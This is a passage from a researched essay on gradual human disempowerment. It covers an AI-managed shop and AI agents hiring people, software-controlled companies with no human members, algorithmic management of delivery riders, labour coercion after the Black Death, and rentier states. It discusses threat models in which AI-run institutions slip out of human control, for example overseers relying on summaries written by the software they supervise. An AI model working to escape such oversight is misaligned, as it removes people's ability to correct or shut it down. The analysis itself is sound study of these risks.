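However, employers need courts less than workers do. An employer who pays only after receiving proof of the work can keep the money, and the worker then has to pursue it. One of the two RentAHuman researchers tried a task, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as the listing required. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Few people would sue over such a small sum, and it is unclear whom they should sue when the requester is a program. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists liability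 for an agent's unlawful instructions as an open question.

### Who the employer is

Luna chose the attendants, but Andon Labs employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. When it opened the shop, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." Andon Labs also signed the lease. A landlord needs a tenant it can sue, and an AI agent cannot be that tenant because the law does not treat it as a person.

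A company, on the other hand, is a legal person, and in theory it may not need any people. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen argued this in a 1986 book, which JURIST revisits in its article on RentAHuman. In his thought experiment, a company buys back all its own shares and then replaces its staff with machines. It would have no owners or employees, but it could still hold property and make contracts.

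In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a practical way to put software in control of a company. A founder sets up a limited liability company, the common American form for small firms, whose owners are called "members". The founder, its only member, writes an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular piece of software determines, then resigns, leaving the company with no members. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule. If that failed, two such companies could own each other.

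Lynn LoPucki, another American legal scholar, took the idea further in 2018. He argued that such companies would be hard to prevent because states and countries compete for company registrations, and a firm registered in a permissive place can do business elsewhere. He worried most about criminal uses. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied the same year that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts were unlikely to accept a company with no members. Scherer's reading seems the safer prediction for a single provocative test case, but it is less reassuring about companies that own each other, because each has a member on paper. The blogger Banapana (2026), writing about Luna, argues that the legal infrastructure for AI-run firms has existed for fifteen years.

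Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would do the same and would also forbid an AI system to own property or to serve as a company's director, officer or manager.

Such laws would do little against gradual disempowerment, because a company could obey even the Ohio bill by appointing a human manager to approve whatever the software recommends. Luna's dismissal of the worker who was late already followed this pattern, since an AI recommended it and people signed it, although the people at Andon Labs also did much of the thinking.

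Legal personhood matters more to whether people could take back control. Andon Labs can close the shop at any time, but a company with no human members would have no owner who could do the same, and somebody would have to persuade a court to dissolve it. A ban on memberless companies is therefore worthwhile, even though it would not affect most AI-run institutions.

### From a shop to a large institution

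These experiments show that an AI agent needs no robots to recruit people, give them work and have them paid, and that some people will accept the work. They do not show that the arrangement is profitable or would survive without supervision. Andon Labs also benefits from the publicity, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing. People may also take such jobs partly for their novelty.

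The commercial failures are weak evidence that AI systems can't run institutions. Lost handbooks and surplus eggs are faults of particular models, and Petersson expects training on more business situations to improve later models. Luna also had to create a business from an empty room, which is harder than working in an established organisation. A large company or ministry already has a payroll, trained staff and customers or taxpayers, so an AI system could take over its decisions one at a time and leave the rest unchanged.

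Andon Market's staff could ignore Luna at little risk because a human company guaranteed their pay, so the shop is a poor guide to how readily other workers would obey an AI manager. Workers whose livelihoods depended on an AI manager's judgement might be much more compliant. They might also be angrier, and a large workforce could have a union, which the shop's three assistants lack.

Supervision would be the hardest thing to scale up. One Andon Labs employee could correct Luna because there were only a few workers to watch and one handbook to remember. In a firm with 100,000 workers, the people in charge would depend on summaries, probably written by the same software whose decisions they were supposed to check. Companies that manage delivery riders by software already operate at roughly that scale.

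## Delivery riders managed by software

China's food delivery platforms are the largest example. More than 10 million people there deliver meals on instructions from an app, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). The two dominant platforms have long been Meituan and Ele.me, which Alibaba owns and now runs as Taobao Flash Sale. Their dispatch software can do much less than the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop. It cannot interview anyone or write a handbook, but it records every late delivery.

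### How the dispatch system works

Delivery platforms use two kinds of riders. Specialised riders work in a fixed area for a minimum time each day and have to take the orders they get, while crowdsourced riders log in when they like and may refuse orders. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) draws on the records of 100,000 riders on one of the two platforms in Beijing and on interviews with 15 riders. Crowdsourced riders made up 63% of the workforce but delivered only about 40% of the orders, so the platform relied mostly on specialised riders, who could not refuse orders.

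When a customer orders, the software chooses a rider based on distance, current workload, weather, traffic and how often the rider has refused orders (Mao, Tian and Liu, 2025, *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*). Specialised riders can offer up to three orders a day to colleagues, but an order that nobody takes within three minutes comes back to them. Crowdsourced riders may pay a fine for refusing an order, and frequent refusals lead to fewer orders later. The refused order goes into a shared pool, where the first rider to tap on it gets it, so the platform loses almost nothing.

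The deadline is usually about 30 minutes after the customer orders. In data that Meituan released to researchers, analysed in *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025), the platform took about 4 minutes on average to offer an order to a rider, who then needed another 10 to collect it, leaving roughly 16 minutes for the trip to the customer. If the kitchen is slow, a rider can report it twice and gain six minutes each time, but the deadlines for other orders in the box don't change. Meituan told Seow and Zhang (2021) that it estimates each journey in four ways, allows the longest and adds a buffer. An individual rider has nobody to negotiate the deadline with, even if it is generous.

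Pay also depends on rank. On one platform that Mao and colleagues describe, riders rise from Bronze to Emperor by collecting points for deliveries and good reviews, and lose points for lateness and bad reviews. An Emperor gets priority for valuable orders and an extra 0.5 yuan per order, a substantial bonus when the usual fee is below 5 yuan. The ranking system also weakens a rider's threat to leave, because a rival company has no reason to honour the points.

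Many riders do not experience this as oppression. The riders Chen and colleagues interviewed liked being sent along convenient routes and getting more time in the rain, and the paper describes their relationship with the platform as "organized but not controlled". The sample was only fifteen riders resting by the roadside, but their view fits the low resistance that most managers see on most days, since workers do not need to be coerced into following instructions they find sensible.

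### Deadlines and accidents

Riders have long complained that platforms keep shortening the time allowed for deliveries (赵, 2026, *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人，新业态劳动者权益保障迎来关键分水岭*). Chinese officials partly accepted this complaint in 2025, when they promised to act against shortened delivery times and linked them to traffic violations and accidents (Global Voices, 2025).

*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources. In a Hangzhou survey, riders took risks in traffic even when they thought a crash was likely, mainly because of time limits and pressure to earn. In Guangzhou, the median working week was 63 hours. But most of these studies surveyed riders only once and relied on self-reports, so they cannot show how many crashes a shorter deadline causes.

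Estimates of how hard riders work also differ widely. The 1,092 riders whom Mao and colleagues surveyed in three cities averaged 39 orders and about 10 hours a day. In the Beijing records, the median rider delivered 15 to 20 orders, and more than half worked three hours or less. Both estimates are probably right, since the survey reached mostly full-time riders, whereas the records included anyone who had made at least one delivery. This mix of riders weakens their leverage, because full-time riders depend on the income and many occasional riders can take over some of their orders.

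### Pay that drivers cannot predict

Detailed evidence on pay comes from Uber drivers in Britain, who can use data protection law to demand their records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the pooled records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which software calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

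Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Its share was largest on the most expensive fares. Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but not for fuel and other costs, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count time spent waiting for work. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

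Binns and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too. The volunteers may also have had more grievances than other drivers.

Their evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023, which looks like the effect of the new pricing. But models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so some of the failure may come from oddities in the data. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

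The loss of a common rate matters more for bargaining. When every driver kept 75% of the fare, drivers could check the deal and campaign to improve it. Under dynamic pricing, drivers may not know whether they share a grievance, and the minority who gain have little reason to join a protest. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking.

Drivers can recover some of the information they have lost by pooling their records. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that organisers used to collect data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and calculate that the platforms' share averaged 30%. The organisers used the results to campaign for a bill, though such a campaign still depends on legislators being willing to act.

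### Logging off together

Riders can strike by switching the app to offline. Some of the Beijing riders already did this individually at busy times to avoid unwanted orders. If enough riders do it together at noon, meals go undelivered, and the platform cannot make up for a missed lunch the next day. In the Beijing data, lunchtime orders peaked at more than four times the hourly average. The city depends on riders much less than the platform does, however, because customers can cook or walk to a restaurant.

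The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei found in a 2021 study, summarised in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that Chinese couriers built solidarity even though they shared no workplace and some might never meet. *Resistance under the Radar*, a study of Ele.me by Chuxuan Liu and Eli Friedman, describes small, quiet strikes that riders arranged over WeChat. Riders targeted the subcontractors who employed them directly, not Ele.me. A local subcontractor is easier to strike against than a national platform, but it cannot rewrite the dispatch software. Dean (2021) reports that the strikes did not always succeed.

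Larger strikes have followed cuts in pay. In 2021 crowdsourced Meituan riders said their weekly earnings had dropped from about 2,800 yuan to 2,000, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers take action against low pay and “tyrannical” policies* (2021). Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong refused orders for a weekend in October 2022 after the company changed how it measured distance, Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reports. Foodpanda replied that it had made the change in response to riders' feedback.

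Meituan's response to a strike in Shanwei, a city in Guangdong province, shows the limits of this tactic. When hundreds of riders stopped work there in April 2023, the company brought in others from neighbouring cities (The China Project, *Meituan couriers go on strike in Shanwei*, 2023). Screenshots that TechNode (2023) could not confirm suggested that it offered them 10 yuan per order, at least twice the usual rate, and a guaranteed 200 yuan a day. Paying double in one city for a few days costs far less than raising pay permanently everywhere. To stop Meituan from bringing in replacements, the strikers would have needed support from riders in the surrounding cities.

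Organisers also face personal risks. Riders for HungryPanda, a delivery company in Sydney, alleged that Chinese police had summoned their relatives in China to stop the riders protesting (Xiao, Zhao and Dziedzic, 2026, *HungryPanda riders say Chinese police intimidating families in China over Sydney protests*). One organiser said that the company had cut her orders after she led protests and that police from her home province had phoned her three times. If she is right, the company used its software to punish her and the state also pressured her.

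### Courts and the European directive

In Europe, courts and regulators have given riders more durable gains. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. That year, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Glovo's delivery riders were employees. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers automatically. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) list these cases in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* and complain that workers have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time.

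Workers who win a lawsuit may also get only part of what they hoped to gain from it. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still paid drivers only for driving to a passenger and for the trip itself.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets common rules for about 43 million platform workers. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how their automated systems judge workers, and only a person may suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing the systems and give workers a private channel to communicate. The channel could increase workers' leverage the most, because it helps scattered workers find each other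 without the employer reading their messages.

Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had some of the required rules. Unions warn that some governments intend to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

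Platforms can also employ riders through subcontractors. In *Employees without Employers* (2026), Bronowicka and Kocher identify this as a structural problem in German food delivery and favour a ban on subcontracted labour. Employee status helps riders much less if their formal employer does not control the software.

### China's agreements on algorithms

The Chinese government has moved faster. In March 2026 the official trade union federation and three partners issued guidelines for negotiations over platforms' labour rules and algorithms. 赵 reports that 18 large platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, road freight and parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers by 10 November. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale agreed to stop fining riders for lateness, and the ride-hailing company Didi wrote the local hourly minimum wage into its agreement. Meituan's 2026 agreement also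 promises more pay for heavy orders and climbing stairs, according to 华尔街见闻's *美团：将提高超重、体积大、步行上下楼等较难配送订单计费权重*.

Some of these changes are less generous than they sound. Meituan replaced its fines with a points card, but riders who are late too often must attend training or stop taking orders for a time, and losing a shift can cost more than a fine. Meituan also logs riders out after 12 hours of deliveries (云飞, 2026, *美团推进算法治理优化*), which protects tired riders but caps their earnings.

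Other changes clearly help riders. Riders in parts of Suzhou now get back the time they spend at red lights, and platforms have promised to try this in Beijing. Since 1 July 2026, a national scheme has insured platform workers against injury on the job at no cost to them, and 34.59 million people had enrolled by the end of that month. It covers riders while they are carrying out an order, even if no one legally employs them. JD, a newer competitor, pays full social insurance for its full-time riders. Alibaba promised in January to cover at least half of riders' social security, according to The Star's *China calls on delivery, ride-hailing firms to respect gig-worker rights* (2026).

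Riders gained these improvements without gaining much bargaining power. The Communist Party controls the only legal union federation, so riders cannot form their own. Officials also acted partly to end a price war among the platforms. The improvements may last, but riders would have few ways to defend them if the government tried to reverse them.

### Who controls the software

Food delivery suggests that an institution can direct physical work without robots. When a rider refuses an order, the software finds another rider faster than a foreman could.

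However, this case does not show AI holding power, because people own Meituan, its managers decide how to balance speed against safety, and officials can summon those managers. On 13 August 2026 the three largest platforms met couriers, academics and lawmakers in Beijing and agreed that day to ease the pressure on riders, according to MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026). Central control lets an owner improve or worsen conditions equally quickly, since one change to a program can reach every rider in a city.

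Riders have won their largest gains through courts, regulators and an official union rather than through their ability to stop deliveries. These institutions do desk work, much of which AI could take over long before robots can carry a meal upstairs. If the institutions stopped responding to people, riders would have to rely on logging off together. When riders did this in Shanwei, Meituan found replacements within about a week.

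## Serfs and enslaved workers: needed but without power

Unlike Meituan, Europe's landlords had nowhere to find replacement workers after the Black Death, the plague that arrived in 1347 and killed about 40% of the continent's population. Most work was manual, no machine could do it, and the surviving peasants grew the food. English peasants gained higher pay and personal freedom, but in much of eastern Europe lords later bound peasants to the land, which suggests that being needed is not enough to give workers power.

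### Pay and freedom in England

The plague killed between 45% and 65% of people in England. *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024) compares how pay then changed for two groups of farm workers. Day labourers' average pay rose from 0.13 shillings a day in 1349 to 0.25 shillings in 1350. Workers on yearly contracts, who ran the lords' own farms and were paid mostly in grain, did not get a lasting rise until the 1370s. Their pay took 80 years to double, from about 25 shillings a year to 50.

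Even a doubled wage did not buy twice as much, because consumer prices rose by 27% in two years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reports that English real wages (wages adjusted for prices) at first fell by about 20%. That figure is based on London building workers, whose trade had collapsed. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% over the same two years. After the initial fall, English real wages rose until the mid-fifteenth century, though historians dispute how many days a year labourers could find work at the recorded rates.

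The law helps to explain the delay. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages, obliged people to accept work when offered it, and pushed them into yearly contracts. In the 1350s lords and richer peasants, who also hired labourers, enforced these rules together. But every employer short of workers had a reason to break them by paying more. Walter and John Sire of Barrowby took Robert Tasker to court for leaving them for a higher salary, which another employer must have offered him. By 1388 Parliament had given way and set new maximum wages well above those paid before the plague.

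Serfdom broke down in a similar way. Serfs owed their lord labour or fees and could not lawfully leave without permission. About half of England's population were serfs in 1300 and 35% in 1400. By 1500, only a few thousand serfs remained. Jedwab and colleagues, drawing on the historian Mark Bailey's study of 28 manors, attribute the decline mainly to serfs leaving for better terms elsewhere. Open resistance achieved less. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, rebels entered London and Richard II promised to free the serfs, but he withdrew the promise once he regained control.

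Borretti's formula, which makes coordination a condition of power, therefore fits the English case poorly. Peasants who left one at a time gained more than those who marched together, and it was the landlords who needed to coordinate but failed to.

Labour scarcity gave peasants better terms and the freedom to change employers, but no say in how the country was run. In 1430, when wages were near their peak, Parliament restricted the vote in county elections to people with freehold land worth 40 shillings a year, roughly a year's pay for a contracted farm worker.

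### Free land and unfree peasants

In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar imagined a country where anyone can farm good land for free. A landowner there has to pay a hired worker at least what he could make on his own farm. That is everything the worker produces, so the owner earns nothing. An owner who does not work can therefore live off the land only if somebody stops the workers from leaving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and idle landowners, but not all three. The American North, for example, had free land and free peasants.

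In Russia the opposite happened, and peasants who were free before 1550 were serfs a century later. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. It could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates and expected them to live off the peasants. But the peasants were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga, and great magnates were luring others away with privileges and protection. The smaller landowners pressed the government to end this competition by forbidding peasants to move.

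Domar explains well why lords wanted serfs, but not why only some got them. He acknowledged that free land produces free farmers unless a government intervenes, and that his hypothesis was "of little value" for England after the Black Death. He suspected that English landlords could not agree, because those who had lost most of their workers wanted peasants to be free to move and those who had lost few did not. His Russian case depends on war and migration, not the plague. Cities in central and eastern Europe had relatively low death rates in the Black Death, and serfdom in the region tightened mainly after 1500, so the plague was at most a distant cause.

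### Class power

In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner pointed out that similar population changes had opposite results in different parts of Europe. He disagreed with economists about the cause and thought the result depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants, which rested ultimately on force. He contrasted western Germany, where villages had long managed common land and bargained with lords as a body, with the east, where lords had directed much of the settlement and villages were weaker.

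Brenner's account supplies the politics that Domar left out, but it is too easy to apply after the fact, because one can infer peasants' strength from whether they became free. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts how later scholars arrived at a different explanation for each society. England is also hard for Brenner's account to explain, because its peasants' best-organised effort failed.

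A more specific political explanation, which Jedwab and colleagues attribute to Peters, is that nobles all over Europe wanted serfdom after the plague, but only rulers who still relied on nobles to fight for them had to grant it. Western kings increasingly paid for standing armies with taxes and loans. On this account, rulers did not need peasants for war, so the peasants' fate depended on whether their ruler needed the nobles.

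### How scarcity can lead to either result

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either reduce or increase coercion. The model begins with one employer and one worker.

The employer first chooses a level of coercion, *g*. This could mean using guards, relying on a friendly judge or confiscating workers' identity papers, as some employers of migrant labour still do. He then sets a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses suffers *g* while escaping and then gets *ū*, the value of life elsewhere, so the employer's offer has to be worth only *ū* − *g*.

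Each extra unit of coercion lets an employer cut by one unit the wage he pays when the worker succeeds. He saves half a unit on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 0.9 units if the worker succeeds nine times in ten. Because more effort makes success more likely, coercion is worth most to employers who want the most effort.

The effort an employer wants from a worker depends on the gap between what the worker's success is worth to the employer and how well the worker could live elsewhere. A shortage of labour raises both. Fewer workers grow less grain, so its price rises, which widens the gap and favours coercion. But town employers also become short of workers and pay more, which narrows the gap.

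Suppose a harvest is worth 10 and life elsewhere is worth 4, a gap of 6. A plague then raises the value of the harvest to 14. If towns are few and the value of life elsewhere rises only to 5, the gap widens to 9 and coercion increases. If thriving towns raise the value of life elsewhere to 10, the gap shrinks to 4 and coercion declines. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the second case. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain kept the harvest valuable.

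Escape is also worth less when other employers use force. If a runaway has a chance γ of ending up with another coercive employer, each unit of coercion elsewhere lowers *ū* by γ/(1 − γ). When γ is one half, *ū* falls by one unit, and when γ is nine-tenths, it falls by nine. A worker whose work is just as useful as before can therefore lose nearly all bargaining power because everyone nearby returns runaways.

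In this model, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, because a more productive one gains more from the worker's effort and so uses more force. This contradicts Duvenaud's idea that being needed limits how bad life can get. Workers also have a reason to avoid learning skills that make them more valuable to their employer, and to learn skills that would help them elsewhere.

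In the main version of the model, each employer coerces workers independently, and the workers never act together. The model shows when coercion is profitable for employers, but not whether lords can persuade a king to allow it or whether peasants can stop them. It is therefore best read as a complement to Brenner's argument.

### Evidence from serf societies

*Was Domar Right?*, by Klein and Ogilvie, uses 1757 records from 11,349 Bohemian serf villages and finds that lords extracted more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land. A later analysis by Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), designed to separate cause from correlation, found the same pattern.

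The Estonian evidence is more persuasive because it comes close to an experiment. Three plagues hit some places harder than others, and how hard a place was hit was unrelated to a long list of earlier local conditions. The worst plague, in 1710–1712, killed about 57% of the population. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) compared these places using thousands of records of what serfs owed their manors. Where more people died, lords demanded more work from the survivors, especially where serfs had few alternatives.

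Estonia's German-speaking elite made up only 3–4% of the population, and Estonians about 90%. The lords acted as judges on their own manors, controlled access to the towns and helped each other recover runaways. Escaped serfs were easy to recognise because they spoke a different language from the elite. Estonians rebelled several times and lost. When the landowners themselves abolished serfdom in 1816–1819, they kept both the land and the labour dues, and living standards fell in the following decades.

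Both studies concern places where serfdom already existed, so they show that scarcity made it harsher but not that scarcity created it. They also cannot show what would have happened to free workers with the vote. But workers sometimes lost the freedom to move. *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, by Jensen, Radu and colleagues, reports that Denmark brought serfdom back in 1733 to keep farmhands from moving.

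### Saint-Domingue before 1791

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, workers were essential but had even less freedom. In 1789 the colony had about half a million enslaved people, 30,000–40,000 whites and nearly as many free people of colour. By common estimates it grew about two-fifths of Europe's sugar and more than half its coffee. Sugar workers also had an unusual opportunity to do damage, because cut cane spoils within days and a stoppage at harvest could ruin a crop.

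Planters prevented this partly through terror. Whipping was routine, and the royal slave code of 1685, the *Code Noir*, prescribed branding and mutilation for runaways and death for striking a master. The code also forbade enslaved people to carry weapons and, to keep them from coordinating, banned gatherings of people who belonged to different owners.

The planters also relied on people who were not white. Enslaved drivers directed the field gangs in return for better food and housing and some authority. Free men of colour, many of whom owned slaves, served in the militia and in the rural police that hunted runaways. French troops and warships backed them up.

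Finally, owners needed workers in general but could still work any one of them to death, because they could buy a replacement. Slave ships were landing more than 30,000 captives a year by the late 1780s, and many died within a few years of arriving. Planters found it cheaper to buy new workers than to keep the existing ones alive. Domar's reasoning explains why planters imported enslaved workers to places with fertile land and few workers, but it doesn't imply any minimum standard of treatment.

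### How the revolt succeeded

The French Revolution divided the people who controlled armed force. Rich planters wanted more independence from Paris, poorer whites resented the planters, and free men of colour demanded equal rights. Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour, led an armed revolt in October 1790, and the colonial authorities executed him. In March 1791 soldiers in Port-au-Prince killed their own colonel.

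That August, delegates from plantations across the northern plain met on a Sunday and agreed to revolt. Many were drivers and coachmen, whose positions let them travel and talk to people on other estates. The planters had given the most freedom to the people they trusted to keep order, and those people organised the revolt. It began on the night of 22 August. Within weeks, tens of thousands had joined and burned hundreds of plantations.

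Burning the sugar economy did not by itself end slavery. France freed the enslaved when it needed them as soldiers, though they had been indispensable as workers for a century. French forces held the main towns, and for two years neither side could win. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain recruited rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, and the French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax ran short of soldiers. He offered freedom to men who would fight for the Republic, and on 29 August 1793 he abolished slavery in the north of the colony. The government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in February 1794.

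Keeping that freedom took another war. Napoleon sent an army in 1802, and yellow fever killed most of the soldiers. When news arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, black officers who had been serving France changed sides. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

Plantation workers had less say than soldiers did. In 1800 Louverture, by then in control of the colony, ordered former slaves to stay on their plantations under military discipline, for a share of the crop. Many wanted small farms of their own, but he needed exports to pay for his army, and land was plentiful. This put him in much the same position as the rulers of Moscow. Having been a slave himself did not remove his incentive to coerce workers.

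### Why it was so rare

Such revolts could fail even where enslaved people greatly outnumbered whites. In Jamaica the ratio was also about ten to one, yet the authorities suppressed a large rising in 1760. They had help from the Maroons, communities descended from escaped slaves, whose treaties obliged them to assist against rebels and return runaways. Revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 failed as well. In each place the whites remained mostly united and the troops obeyed orders.

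The Jamaican revolt of 1831–1832 comes closest to testing what essential workers could achieve by stopping work. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned for workers to refuse to return to the fields after Christmas unless they received wages. Up to 60,000 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people took part. The protest soon became an armed conflict, and soldiers and militia crushed it within weeks. Hundreds of rebels died in the fighting or were hanged.

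These workers did essential work and had coordinated on a large scale, so by Borretti's formula they should have had power, but they had very little on the island. Their revolt helped persuade the British Parliament to abolish slavery in 1833, though this required a distant institution that responded to public opinion and did not depend wholly on the planters. Like the Chinese delivery riders, the Jamaicans gained most from a decision that other people made. Essential work and coordination seem to give workers power only when the ruler cannot or will not use force to end the stoppage.

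### What being needed is worth

Being needed can protect people from the worst treatment if nobody else can do their work. The Black Death gives unusually direct evidence of this. Townspeople blamed Jews for the plague and killed or expelled half of Europe's Jewish communities. Jedwab and colleagues, citing their earlier study of 124 cities, report that persecution was less likely where the plague had killed more people and survivors therefore needed Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders more. This protection was about 50% stronger in cities where Jews lent money, but it disappeared where other lenders were nearby.

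Workers who are needed get better pay when employers compete for them and they can leave, as in England. When they cannot leave, employers have a stronger reason to hold them by force. Being needed does not give workers a share in government in either case. English labourers gained no vote from it, and the people of Saint-Domingue won their freedom with an army.

This complicates the prediction that manual wages will rise when AI makes cognitive work cheap, because the same rise in the value of manual work would make coercion more profitable. Workers' alternatives would also change, and not necessarily for the better. After the Black Death, workers could turn to cheap land or jobs in towns, whereas cognitive automation would remove office work, one of the main alternatives to a manual job today. Competition among employers could still protect workers by raising wages, unless employers coordinated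 better than England's landlords did. Coordination might be easier for firms that left hiring and pay to similar AI systems.

### Human overseers

The comparison with AI-run institutions is weak in several respects. Serfs and slaves had almost no legal rights, whereas most manual workers today can resign, sue and vote, and would have time to resist an institution that tried to take those rights away. Planters and lords also wanted luxury, status and, in the colonies, racial domination. An AI-run institution might pursue none of these goals and treat its workers better, or have less interest in them.

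The largest difference is that every past overseer was human. Lords and planters had to delegate supervision to bailiffs, drivers and militiamen, who could take bribes, look away or join a revolt. The drivers who joined the revolt in Saint-Domingue did more damage because they knew how the plantations worked. An AI system that watched the workers would not share their grievances or help them plan a revolt, and it could watch far more of them for the same money. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more coercion when it becomes cheaper, and workers are worse off. But until robots can bring back runaways, people have to do it, and they can refuse.

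## Migrant workers in the Gulf oil states

Gulf employers rarely need to have runaway workers brought back, because a migrant who walks out of a job can lose the right to live in the country. Immigration officials therefore do much of what a lord's bailiff did under serfdom. The Arab oil states are the main examples of the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues treat as a precedent for governments funded by AI. The comparison fits these countries' citizens fairly well, but it leaves out the foreigners who do most of the work.

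### Living on oil

The usual definition of a rentier state comes from the economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Such a state lives mainly on rent, which is income from owning something such as an oil field. The rent comes from abroad, few people produce it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 2–3% of the labour force.

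A government funded by oil hands out money to its citizens instead of taxing them. In the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices largely unrelated to its market value. The state later provided free or very cheap public services and gave government jobs to most citizens who wanted them. Beblawi thought that people who paid virtually no tax would demand much less say in politics.

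Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. But Beblawi insisted that the rent must come from abroad, because rent earned at home depends on a productive domestic economy. A country whose AI companies sold mostly to foreigners would therefore resemble Kuwait more than one whose AI companies sold to local firms and households. Oil revenue pays officials' salaries, but AI could both fund a ministry and do its paperwork, so an AI-funded government might need its citizens even less than Kuwait's does.

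### Does oil income hinder democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil wealth makes governments less democratic. He proposed that governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, that they can spend more on internal security, and that their economies can grow without the social changes that usually lead to democracy. The tax explanation matters most for the comparison with AI, but it has critics. Ross quotes one of them, the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

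Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because whatever made Saudi Arabia authoritarian may have been there before the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore followed individual countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy or hold back transitions to it. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

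Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but less than half as often after 1980. Foreign companies kept most oil profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. This is the more convincing account, since the theory predicts an effect only when the money reaches the government. Later reanalyses disagree about whether the result holds under other statistical methods. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, still see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, though they find substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

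Oil states may become more democratic when their oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, though they remained much less democratic than countries without oil. A state funded by AI might never become more democratic in this way, because AI profits do not run out as an oil field does.

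Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democracies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that democracies will decay. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The studies therefore support the prediction only indirectly for countries where people already vote.

### Who does the work

The Gulf Research Center's *GCC* tables compile official statistics for the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) do not publish the share of foreigners in their populations, so the figures for those two countries are outside estimates.

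| Country | Population, mid-2024 | Foreigners in the population | Foreigners in the private-sector workforce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
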